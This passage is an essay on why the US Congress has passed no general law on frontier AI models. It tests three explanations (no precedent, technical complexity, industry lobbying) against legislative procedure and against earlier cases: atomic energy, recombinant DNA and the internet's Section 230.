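# Why legislatures find frontier AI hard to regulate: lack of precedent, technical complexity and industry lobbying

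## How Congress makes technology law, and three explanations for its inaction on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models. The same model can write software, draft a contract or search a bank's computers for security flaws. As of early December 2026, the US Congress has passed no general law on such models.

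In polls, most Americans say they want government rules for AI. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that the House and Senate had dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), members have introduced hundreds of bills that mention artificial intelligence since 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and none of those gave the government broad authority over how companies develop or use AI.

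People who follow the subject usually attribute Congress's inaction on frontier AI to one of three causes: the technology has no precedent, lawmakers do not understand it, or the industry lobbies against rules. All three explanations are plausible but hard to test, because Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects, and bills can fail in many ways.

### From introduction to signature

After a member introduces a bill, the House or Senate refers it to a committee with jurisdiction over its subject. AI fits this system badly because it touches commerce, science, the courts and defense. The House can refer one bill to several committees, and any of them can delay it by not acting.

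The committee's chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing, where witnesses testify, and whether it gets a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill can block it by leaving it off the agenda. House members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, usually including some from majority members willing to defy their leaders.

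The Speaker controls the House floor schedule and, in practice, the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for most contested bills. Uncontested bills can go through a faster procedure that requires two thirds of the votes. A Speaker who sees no need for a law can therefore usually block it. In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson saw no need for a law regulating AI companies. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

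Unlike the House, the Senate lets members debate a bill indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to stop. This practice, the filibuster, means that most bills need 60 votes to proceed. Republicans hold 53 seats in the Congress that sits until January 2027, so they need seven Democrats for almost anything contested. The majority leader decides which bills get floor time, but even his support may not be enough. Majority Leader John Thune was drafting an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September 2026, while his deputy, John Barrasso, told reporters he saw no solution close to a vote, Roll Call reported. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on a possible markup and doubted whether the two parties would agree.

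Even among Senate bills that reached the floor in the Congresses of 2019–20 and 2021–22, only about 45 percent went on to the House, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024), a research group that tracks how far bills get. Both chambers must then pass identical text. The president can sign the result or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Leaders rarely give weeks of floor time to a bill they expect the president to veto, so a veto threat can stop a bill before it comes to a vote. President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the Congress elected that November to want heavier regulation than the president will sign.

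Bills also expire. Each Congress lasts two years, and whatever has not passed by the end dies and must start again.

Members of Congress introduced 10,762 bills in 2023, of which 172 passed the House, 76 passed the Senate and 34 became law (Howerter, 2024, *2023 congressional recap*). The remaining bills could still advance for another year, but the great majority of bills never reach a floor vote in either chamber. Because a bill's supporters must win at every stage, its opponents can stop it at any one of them. An explanation of Congress's inaction therefore needs to identify the stage at which a bill stopped and the person or vote that stopped it.

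### Reconciliation and must-pass bills

Two routes avoid part of this. The first is reconciliation, a budget procedure that limits Senate debate so that a bill can pass by simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, however, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or changes them only incidentally, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A requirement that private companies test their models would clearly break this rule. A condition attached to federal money has a better chance, which is one reason a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws appeared in a 2025 spending bill. The Senate removed the moratorium, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research and policy.

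The other route is the must-pass bill, one that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defense authorization or the bills that fund the government. Members attach unrelated or loosely related measures to it, and the whole package passes together. This is now an ordinary way to make law, and research described by the Center for Effective Lawmaking finds that more bills become law inside other measures than on their own. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, give the example of Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican. None of the 59 bills he introduced in the Congress of 2023–24 became law on its own, but large parts of 11 of them became law inside other bills.

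Nearly half of the AI laws that the Congressional Research Service counted were provisions in defense or spending bills. The broadest of them, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up a White House office and coordinated federal research. It passed as part of that year's defense authorization. The authorization for 2026 also included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

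These are mostly rules for the government's own conduct, which are easier to attach to a must-pass bill. The armed services committees and party leaders assemble the defense bill, and they have little reason to endanger it for a disputed rule on private companies that falls under another committee's jurisdiction. An amendment on Pentagon procurement carries no such risk. Using a must-pass bill avoids a separate floor fight, but it leaves even more of the decision to a few leaders.

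Power has been moving toward those leaders for some time. Volden and Wiseman find that the average House committee chair in 2023–24 had about one of their own bills become law, the lowest figure in records going back to 1973. They trace the decline to mid-1990s reforms that concentrated power in the majority party's leadership. A chair can still block a bill as easily as ever but increasingly needs a leader's help to pass one.

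### How often bills become law

The last complete Congress, the 118th, sat from January 2023 to January 2025. It enacted 274 public laws, 34 in its first session (National Archives, *118th Congress*) and 240 in its second (National Archives). Rogers (2025), of the bill-tracking company BillTrack50, puts the number of measures introduced at 19,316, so about 1.4 percent became law. The rate for bills alone is slightly higher, because the 19,316 measures include resolutions that only express an opinion or change a chamber's own rules.

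Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) called that Congress the least productive since at least the 1980s, and pointed to repeated budget standoffs and to the infighting in which House Republicans removed their own Speaker. But all recent Congresses have passed only a small share of their bills. POPVOX (2011), a company that tracks legislation, found rates of 3 to 6 percent for the Congresses from 1999 to 2010. The website Legis1 counted 101 laws passed in the present Congress's first 534 days.

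The closest equivalent figures for AI come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which found 171 AI-related bills proposed in Congress in 2023 and 221 in 2024. At the general rate, about six of these 392 bills would have become law. At least four did, all in 2024, and the report's figure leaves out any passed in 2023. These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful. Both counts also miss measures that became law inside larger bills.

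A typical AI bill did about as well as a typical bill on any other subject, so its failure needs no special explanation. Contrary to a common argument, the failure of hundreds of such bills does not prove that Congress is peculiarly unable to deal with AI.

It does not fully explain Congress's inaction on frontier AI, though. The 274 laws include measures to name post offices, which nobody opposes. Bills that put new duties on rich and powerful companies surely pass less often, but nobody has a clean figure for how often. The AI bills that passed differ from those that failed mostly in their content. Congress has paid for AI research and told agencies how to use AI, but it has largely left alone the companies that develop frontier models. It is more useful to compare these bills with other attempts to regulate a new technology or a powerful industry, one at a time.

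The same caution applies to the states, which people often cite as proof that Congress could act if it wanted to. Stanford HAI counted 150 AI-related state laws in 2025, and Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted another 109 by July 1, 2026. Part of the gap with Congress exists because there are 50 state legislatures, and at least some of them pass a far larger share of their bills on any subject. In New York, 11 percent of the bills introduced in 2023–24 became law, according to Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025), even though about half of all bills there had a sponsor in only one house and so had no chance of passing. New York's rate is roughly eight times the federal rate.

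### Three explanations as testable claims

**No precedent.** "There is no precedent" can mean four separate things, and they come apart when one looks for evidence.

Lack of precedent can mean that drafters have no model statute to copy. If that were the obstacle, federal bills should have moved more easily once other governments had written one. The European Union's AI Act began to apply in February 2025, and that September California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols. Federal drafters now have examples to work from, and the main House bill of 2026, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require something quite similar to SB 53, but it had still not become law by December.

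Lack of precedent can mean that no agency is responsible. Drugs have the Food and Drug Administration and aircraft have the Federal Aviation Administration, but frontier AI has no regulator of its own. If this explanation is right, bills should fail because legislators disagree about who should enforce them. Roll Call's survey of the 2026 bills offers some support. Trahan wants the work in the Commerce Department, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal gives testing to the Energy Department, and one by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran lets Homeland Security order a model shut down. With three departments involved, three sets of committees have a claim to jurisdiction. It is unclear whether those competing claims stopped any of the bills.

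Lack of precedent can mean that no disaster has yet forced Congress to act. Congress passed the drug safety law of 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people. If AI regulation depends on a similar disaster, bills should gain sponsors and hearing dates after serious incidents, and narrow laws should pass first where victims are easy to identify. Warnings alone should have little effect. In September 2026, while the industry itself was issuing dire warnings, several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly policy lunch.

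Finally, it can mean that there is no agreed definition of AI. The Congressional Research Service takes this problem seriously. A definition has to be broad enough to survive technical change and narrow enough that a company can tell whether the law covers it, and "AI" includes everything from facial recognition to chatbots. Yet Congress put a definition into law in 2020. A bill on frontier models can also avoid much of the problem by using a compute threshold, which applies the law only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 combined such a threshold with one for cost. Thresholds go out of date, but they can be updated. If definitions were holding Congress back, broad AI bills should run into more trouble than frontier bills.

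**Technical complexity.** This explanation also combines two claims. The first is that lawmakers lack knowledge that others have. Advice can fix this, so the claim predicts that bills advance after members learn more, that well-advised legislatures pass more bills than badly advised ones, and that drafts contain mistakes an expert would catch. The second is that nobody has this knowledge yet because the science is unsettled, so better briefings don't help. This claim predicts that experts disagree with each other, and that lawmakers who understand the subject will propose testing and disclosure before they propose fixed technical standards.

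Congress has heard a great deal of testimony on AI. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. No general law followed, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that Congress has not acted because it does not understand AI, though hearing more witnesses does not guarantee that members understand more. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the present one, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 to 37 percent, while academia's fell from 26 to 15 percent and government's from 35 to 10 percent. This could mean that industry has captured the conversation or, as the same report also suggests, simply that companies now build most frontier models and so know most about them.

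Some of the uncertainty is real, because making AI systems reliably follow human goals and values is still a research problem, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A law cannot require companies to meet a safety standard that no one knows how to measure, but it can require them to report what they tested and found.

**Industry lobbying.** Companies could hinder regulation by opposing it or by disagreeing among themselves. If opposition is the cause, bills should stall or be narrowed after the industry objects, and pass when it consents. If division is the cause, the industry should have no single position for Congress to accept or defy. Some firms will back a bill while others fight it, and members can find a company that supports whatever they already thought. Division may also help a bill, since a sponsor backed by one large developer can deny that the rules are unworkable.

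Spending totals cannot show which of these explanations is right. Companies lobby for laws as well as against them, and a large budget may only show that the outcome is in doubt. Lawmakers' statements are also hard to interpret, because one persuaded by lobbyists sounds the same as one who already agreed with them. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who was retiring and had no further Senate race to fund, told Roll Call that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself and that Congress could then codify some of it. That may well be his honest view. Better evidence would be a bill that changed after a company asked for the change, or a law that much of the industry wanted and failed to get.

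### Rival explanations

Some explanations for the inaction have little to do with AI as a technology. The most obvious is that the leaders who can block a bill oppose a law. If so, bills should stall before a floor vote whatever their quality, and their prospects should change when new leaders take office. This explanation fits September 2026 well, when the president called the alarm about AI a hoax and the Speaker preferred self-regulation. It fits less well before 2025, when a different president had used executive orders to require reports from developers of powerful models and Congress still passed no general AI law. Leaders' opposition may also result from lobbying, in which case this explanation and the lobbying one describe the same chain of events.

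Party conflict is another possible explanation, but a simple left-right split does not describe the dispute well. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz measured the positions that interest groups took on bills at introduction, including bills that later died in committee, and found that moderate proposals get further than partisan ones. If AI bills were failing because they are partisan, the bipartisan ones should be getting through. Yet all three of the 2026 bills described above have sponsors from both parties, and they are stuck too. These sponsors may not represent the views of their parties as a whole, however.

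State power may be a better explanation. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, meaning that federal law would displace them, and it has lost support among some Democrats and AI safety advocates as a result. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. The alternative is a federal floor, which sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force, but companies would still have to follow many different laws. If state power is the real obstacle, negotiators should be able to agree on most duties for developers but not on what happens to state laws. Each new state law would also give companies more reason to want preemption and states more to lose from it.

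The last rival explanation is that Congress is right to wait. The Congressional Research Service sets out the case: existing laws and agencies can deal with many of the harms, the industry is taking steps of its own, early rules would fall hardest on small companies, and the United States could lose its lead over China. People who sincerely hold this view should be willing to support narrow laws against harms that have already appeared, and to say what evidence would change their minds about broader laws. If their objections stay the same whatever happens, they probably have another motive.

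### The Collingridge dilemma

The argument over waiting to regulate a technology is older than AI, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, it is easy to change, but no one can foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission considered the car's most serious problem to be the dust it raised from untarred roads. No one could have written a sensible law on traffic congestion or suburban sprawl then, and by the time those problems were obvious, people had built their cities around the car.

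Opponents of early AI rules stress that Congress would be guessing, while supporters stress that waiting may leave it too late to act. A Stanford study by Florence G'sell, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls AI regulation "both urgently needed and unpredictable" and says that governments cannot wait for complete information, because by then it may be too late to alter the technology's course.

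Collingridge favored decisions that are easy to correct later, since better forecasting would not remove the dilemma. Applied to legislation, this favors laws that expire or come up for review, thresholds that an agency can adjust, and duties to disclose and report, which produce the information that early lawmakers lack. The dilemma is therefore a reason to avoid a detailed permanent code, but hardly a reason to avoid a reporting law. It also cannot by itself explain why Congress in particular has not acted, since California's legislature faced the same uncertainty about the same models when it passed SB 53.

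## Atomic energy, gene splicing and the internet: how Congress handled earlier new technologies

Congress has faced at least three earlier technologies with little law to build on: atomic energy in 1945, recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another) in the 1970s, and the commercial internet in the 1990s. It put atomic energy under government ownership within a year of Hiroshima. It spent much of 1977 on bills about recombinant DNA and passed none. For the internet, it passed a criminal ban and broad protection from liability in the same act. All three technologies were new, so newness alone cannot explain the different results.

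### Atomic energy and the May-Johnson bill

Before August 1945, almost nobody in Congress knew that the United States was building an atomic bomb. The government hid funding for the army's Manhattan Project in several agencies' budgets. Only four members, the chairmen of the House and Senate committees on appropriations and military affairs, reviewed the funding requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of how Congress came to oversee atomic energy.

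Two War Department lawyers had begun drafting an atomic energy law before the bombing of Hiroshima. They had no statute to copy, so they modeled their agency on the Manhattan Project. A commission of part-time members would control all atomic materials, plants and research. A full-time administrator, who could be a serving military officer, would run it day to day, and the president would have little power to remove the administrator or the members. Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on October 3, 1945. President Harry Truman sent Congress a message in support the same day.

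The House referred the bill to May's own committee, and May allowed one day of hearings, with witnesses close to the War Department. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and Edward Condon, who had all worked on the bomb, called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion," as quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. They and their colleagues wanted civilian control and feared the bill's secrecy rules. Breaking those rules could have brought up to ten years in prison, according to the science writer Daniel Garisto.

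These scientists were easy to organize because the army had gathered them in a few large laboratories. By the end of October, Garisto writes, the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Their new Federation of Atomic Scientists had a small office and one secretary, but the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and a large federation of labor unions took their side. May gave way and held a second day of hearings.

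Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer thought the bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, while many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories fought it. They disagreed about who should be in charge, but none of them doubted what the bomb could do.

May's committee approved the bill in November, but it went no further because Truman had privately withdrawn his support. Garisto and the National WWII Museum credit the scientists' campaign. The Congressional Research Service, relying on the official history of the atomic program, says instead that the White House noticed how little authority the bill left to the president. The accounts are compatible. Condon later said that Truman had endorsed the bill without reading it, and the scientists' protests delayed it for weeks, during which his staff did read it. Without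 the president's objection, though, it is unclear whether a few dozen physicists would have beaten the War Department.

### McMahon's special committee

The Senate could not agree on which committee should handle the bill. Several senators objected that sending it to Military Affairs would suggest that atomic energy was only a weapon. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, had already proposed a joint House-Senate committee to study the subject. The Senate adopted his resolution without debate, but the House ignored it; Truman's allies there preferred the existing committees.

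Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, then won Vandenberg's support for a Senate-only special committee. The Senate created it on October 22, 1945, and made McMahon chairman despite his lack of seniority. Most temporary committees could only investigate, but this one could also send bills to the floor. Vandenberg argued for a small committee that could work fast and keep secrets. The majority leader, Alben Barkley, wanted its members to come from the committees that might otherwise claim the subject, such as Commerce, Foreign Relations and Naval Affairs. The American Institute of Physics' *U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy records, 1945-1946* lists Johnson, the sponsor of the rival bill, among the committee's 11 members.

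The committee met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, with Condon as its scientific adviser. The National WWII Museum describes senators spending most of November and December 1945 learning physics. But in Weiner's *Interview of Edward Condon* (1973), Condon recalled only one or two sessions at the National Bureau of Standards, with a lecture and a Geiger counter, in which the senators learned that protons and neutrons existed. Tom Connally of Texas complained that they did not want to become nuclear physicists.

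Senators probably did not need to understand atomic physics to regulate atomic energy. They had to decide who should own the nuclear material, who should command the program and what scientists could publish. They could judge those questions themselves as long as someone on the staff could tell them how a clause would affect a laboratory. This case gives little support to the idea that legislators must master a technology before they can regulate it, but it does suggest that they need an adviser who works for them and not for the agency that wrote the bill.

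McMahon's bill of December 20 created a commission of five full-time civilians whom the president could remove. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, opposed it. According to Atomic Archive, he thought it was weak on security and included too few military members, and he expected full-time posts to deter eminent people. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The senators responded by rewriting the section "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information" and adding a committee through which the armed services could advise the commission and appeal to the president. The changes removed much of the openness the scientists had wanted, but made it harder for opponents to claim that the bill would help spies.

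McMahon's committee approved the bill unanimously, and the Senate passed it on June 1. In the House, supporters of the May-Johnson approach tried to send it to May's committee for "further study." They failed, and the House passed the bill by more than three to one. Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, ten months after May and Johnson introduced their bill.

### Why the atomic law passed so quickly

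Congress had already seen what the technology could do. The bomb had destroyed two cities, and nobody had to argue from forecasts.

The government also owned nearly everything that it was about to regulate. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and of every plant that could make enough for a weapon. It canceled private patents on inventions useful only for producing such material or for weapons, with compensation, and allowed the death penalty for some violations committed with intent to injure the United States. These terms go far beyond any of the AI bills described so far, but they took very little from anyone, because companies such as DuPont had built and run atomic plants as government contractors and no company was selling atomic power. Some House members complained that the commission would shut private enterprise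 out of the field, but they were outvoted. Like most of the AI laws that Congress has passed since 2020, the act largely set rules for the government's own work.

Congress admitted in the first section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that it could not foresee the civilian effects of atomic energy, and that "any legislation will necessarily be subject to revision from time to time." This is close to Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to correct. In 1954 Congress rewrote the law to let private companies build and run reactors.

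The worst mistake in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was diplomatic rather than technical. The act's secrecy rules cut off Britain, which had helped to build the bomb on a promise of continued cooperation. The Senate had never seen that agreement because the executive branch had kept it secret. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, told Winston Churchill in 1952 that the act would not have existed if senators had known of the agreement.

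### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The act also created a permanent Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from one party. Every bill that was mainly about atomic energy went to this committee, which ended the disputes over which committee should handle them. It could send identical bills to both chambers at once, a power that no other permanent joint committee has had in modern times. Between 1958 and 1977, the House and Senate needed a conference committee to settle their differences on only four of the commission's annual authorization bills.

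The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed," and the committee saw secret data that other committees could not. It averaged about 20 staff when most committees could hire only ten. It also gained further powers over the years (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974). From 1963 it reviewed the commission's entire budget before Congress voted any money, and many agreements and contracts could not take effect until they had been before the committee for 30 to 60 days.

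Congress had not planned all of this. The act left the committee's structure vague, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that personalities and circumstances made it one of the most powerful committees in history.

The Joint Committee eventually lost those powers because it was so close to the program it supervised. The 1954 act had charged the commission with both promoting nuclear power and policing its safety, and the committee took on both jobs as well. In 1957 it backed a law that capped what companies would have to pay after a reactor accident, because they would not build reactors without a cap. In its 1974 handbook, the committee took credit for having "expedited and supported" the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines, an expanded power program and a new type of reactor called the fast breeder. Seven of its 18 members that year came from Washington, New Mexico, Tennessee,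 Idaho and Nevada, states with large atomic laboratories, plants or test sites.

These ties mattered little to most members of Congress while atomic energy was mainly a weapons program. But by the early 1970s, people in many parts of the country were fighting over reactor safety and radioactive waste, and members who doubted the program had no other committee to turn to. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave responsibility for safety to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In January 1977 the House took away the Joint Committee's power over legislation and divided its subjects among the standing committees, which stood to gain because energy had become far more important after the 1973 oil embargo. Congress abolished the Joint Committee that September, and *42 USC 2258* now assigns its old responsibilities to whichever committees have jurisdiction.

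The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the best evidence that Congress can overcome divided jurisdiction when it wants to, and the 2026 proposals for a special committee on AI follow the same reasoning. A single committee also gives an industry one place to lobby. When several committees share a subject, a bill is easier to block, but a skeptical member has a better chance of getting a hearing.

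### Recombinant DNA: the guidelines and the Cambridge ban

Biologists warned about the dangers of their own work, whereas the physicists had fought a bill that came from the government. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as splicing genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, a bacterium with relatives that live in the human gut.

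In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how gene-splicing research could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Experiments judged harmless could be done on an ordinary bench, riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few should not be done at all.

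The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a university that ignored them could lose its grants. They did not bind companies that took no federal money. That gap was small in 1976 but sure to grow. Genentech, one of the first companies built on gene splicing, was founded that year.

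Local politicians acted before Congress did. Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own scientists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a frequent opponent of Harvard, held televised hearings, and in July 1976 the city council voted to halt P3 and P4 work in the city for three months, which it later extended. The city also appointed a board of residents with no stake in the research, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council made this an ordinance in February 1977.

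Cambridge residents reached a workable decision on gene splicing in about half a year, even though Nobel laureates disagreed about the subject. This suggests that ordinary people can handle technical rules. However, their task was easier than that of a legislature starting from nothing, because the NIH had already written most of the rules.

### The Kennedy and Rogers bills of 1977

By early 1977 Congress had more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA. The Carter administration wanted a law, and the two most important sponsors chaired the House and Senate health subcommittees. In the Senate, Edward Kennedy proposed having an independent commission regulate the research, with most of its members from outside the field, and letting states and cities set stricter rules. In the House, Paul Rogers proposed having the health department extend the NIH guidelines to everyone, including companies,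 and giving states and cities much less room to depart from them.

Both bills had hearings and powerful supporters. Kennedy's bill got through committee in July but never came to a vote in the full Senate. Rogers's bill stalled in the House Commerce Committee under its chairman, Harley Staggers, and a milder version in 1978 also failed to reach the floor.

Biologists did much to stop the gene-splicing bills. Many of those who had called for caution in 1974 were appalled that it might lead to federal inspectors, licenses and fines. The American Society for Microbiology coordinated a campaign, universities joined it, and 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter warning that the bills would do more harm than the experiments. Gaylord Nelson, a Democrat on Kennedy's own committee, offered a softer substitute. The campaign had little money by the standards of a large industry, but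 it worked because the lobbyists were also the experts, and members of Congress could not easily separate what these scientists knew from what they wanted.

The scientists also had new evidence. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it received. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, one of the inventors of gene splicing, reported that bacteria could join DNA from different species on their own. If this already happened in nature, the experiments seemed less alarming. Kennedy cited the findings in September when he dropped his bill and suggested extending the existing guidelines for a year instead.

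Some of this evidence was oversimplified by the time it reached Congress. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the agreement at Falmouth was narrower than the version scientists circulated in Washington. The participants were confident about the weakened strain, but less so about what might happen if its new genes passed to hardier bacteria. Still, better evidence over the next two years also suggested that the risk was low. Government researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected.

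Those who still wanted a federal law disagreed about whether it should override local rules. Researchers disliked regulation, but many would have accepted a federal statute that overrode local rules because they especially disliked having a different rule in every university town. Environmental groups and Cambridge's defenders wanted a federal minimum that local governments could exceed. Kennedy's bill leaned toward the second position and Rogers's toward the first, so no version was acceptable to everyone who favored legislation.

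The guidelines made it easy for Congress to give up on a bill. Most gene-splicing laboratories depended on federal grants and so already had rules to follow, which meant Congress could pass nothing without leaving most of them unregulated.

### Was it right to pass no law?

The biologists who opposed the bills were right on the main question of fact. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant bacteria in the decades since. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979, and in 1982 the government approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. A law that specified containment levels might have kept costly precautions in place for years after scientists stopped believing in the danger.

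That is a reason for Congress not to write technical standards into a statute, but a weaker reason to reject the bills of 1977. Rogers's bill relied on guidelines that an agency could relax, as the NIH later did. It would mainly have extended coverage to private companies and added a power to punish violations. There was some need for this. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. No harm resulted, but the public learned of it from a journalist. Companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily, since an accident or another dispute like the one in Cambridge would have hurt them badly.

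Congress's inaction on gene splicing therefore turned out well, but for reasons that may not apply to other technologies. Researchers could test the feared hazard in a sealed laboratory, and the results were reassuring. A public agency also paid for most of the research and could attach conditions to its money. This second reason clearly doesn't apply to frontier AI, because private investors fund it and no grant-making agency can make a developer comply by threatening to withdraw funding.

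### The internet and the Communications Decency Act

Congress dealt with the commercial internet as part of a huge bill rewriting the rules for telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. All of those industries wanted the bill in some form. In 1995, while Congress was working on it, private companies were just taking over the internet's main lines from the government, and most members had never been online.

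Senator James Exon of Nebraska showed colleagues a blue binder of pornography printed from the internet. His Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online or to display it where they could see it. Few senators wanted to vote against that with an election coming, and in June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add the act to the telecommunications bill.

Meanwhile, a New York state court decision in May 1995 had made it legally riskier for an online service to remove offensive posts than to do nothing. Under the law that judges had developed for print, a publisher was responsible for everything in its pages, while a bookstore was responsible for a book only if it knew, or should have known, what was in it. In 1991 a federal court had treated the online service CompuServe like a bookstore because it did not review what people posted. The New York court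 treated CompuServe's rival Prodigy like a publisher because Prodigy did remove offensive posts, so Prodigy could be sued over an anonymous message that accused a brokerage of fraud.

Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote a bill to reverse the Prodigy decision. They presented it as a better way to protect children than Exon's, because companies and parents could filter material without government censors. The online services supported it. In August the House added it to its version of the telecommunications bill by 420 votes to 4. House and Senate negotiators kept both measures, although the sponsors had meant them as alternatives. President Bill Clinton signed the package in February 1996.

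The next year, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent material as a violation of free speech. The Cox-Wyden measure survived as Section 230 of the Communications Act.

### What Section 230 does, and why both sides cite it

The first of Section 230's two main parts, 26 words long, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else has posted. If a user defames somebody on a website, the victim can sue the user but not the site. The second part protects a service from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the Constitution would bar the government from censoring that material. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, but federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply to online services.

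Courts soon read Section 230 broadly. In 1995 an anonymous America Online user posted advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received a flood of threats and asked the company to take the posts down, but more appeared. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that he could not sue the company even though he had warned it. The old rule for bookstores might have let him sue, but Section 230 had replaced that too. Few members of Congress had probably thought about such a case. Jeff Kosseff found in his history of the section, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), that the press had barely noticed it when the law passed.

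People who want light rules for AI see Section 230 as a success. It declared that the internet should remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation," and American companies came to dominate the industry. Senator Ted Cruz has held up the Clinton administration's approach to the internet as a model for AI. Others cite a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access as a precedent for a moratorium on state AI laws. The timing is consistent with their view of Section 230, and companies that host other people's words could hardly have grown so fast if they could have been sued over each post. But it is unclear how much of American dominance the law explains, since the country also had most of the venture capital, the leading software companies and a very large home market.

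Critics of Congress's light regulation of the internet also cite Section 230. By the time social media companies were using algorithms to choose what billions of people saw, the law was two decades old and whole businesses depended on it. Congress has significantly narrowed it only once, for sex trafficking in 2018, and later bills on online privacy failed. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a 2023 hearing on AI by saying, "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media." He and Senator Josh Hawley then proposed to deny Section 230's protection to generative AI. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected.

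Both sides apply the precedent of Section 230 too broadly. The law protects companies from liability for other people's words, but a chatbot writes its own, and Cox and Wyden have said they did not mean the law to cover that. Section 230 was also a deliberate change to libel law in favor of one industry, not an example of Congress leaving a technology alone, and it has proved very hard to reverse. The closer equivalent for AI would be a statute that protects developers from lawsuits or state rules. The history of Section 230 suggests that Congress should put an expiration date in such a law.

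### Which lack of precedent mattered

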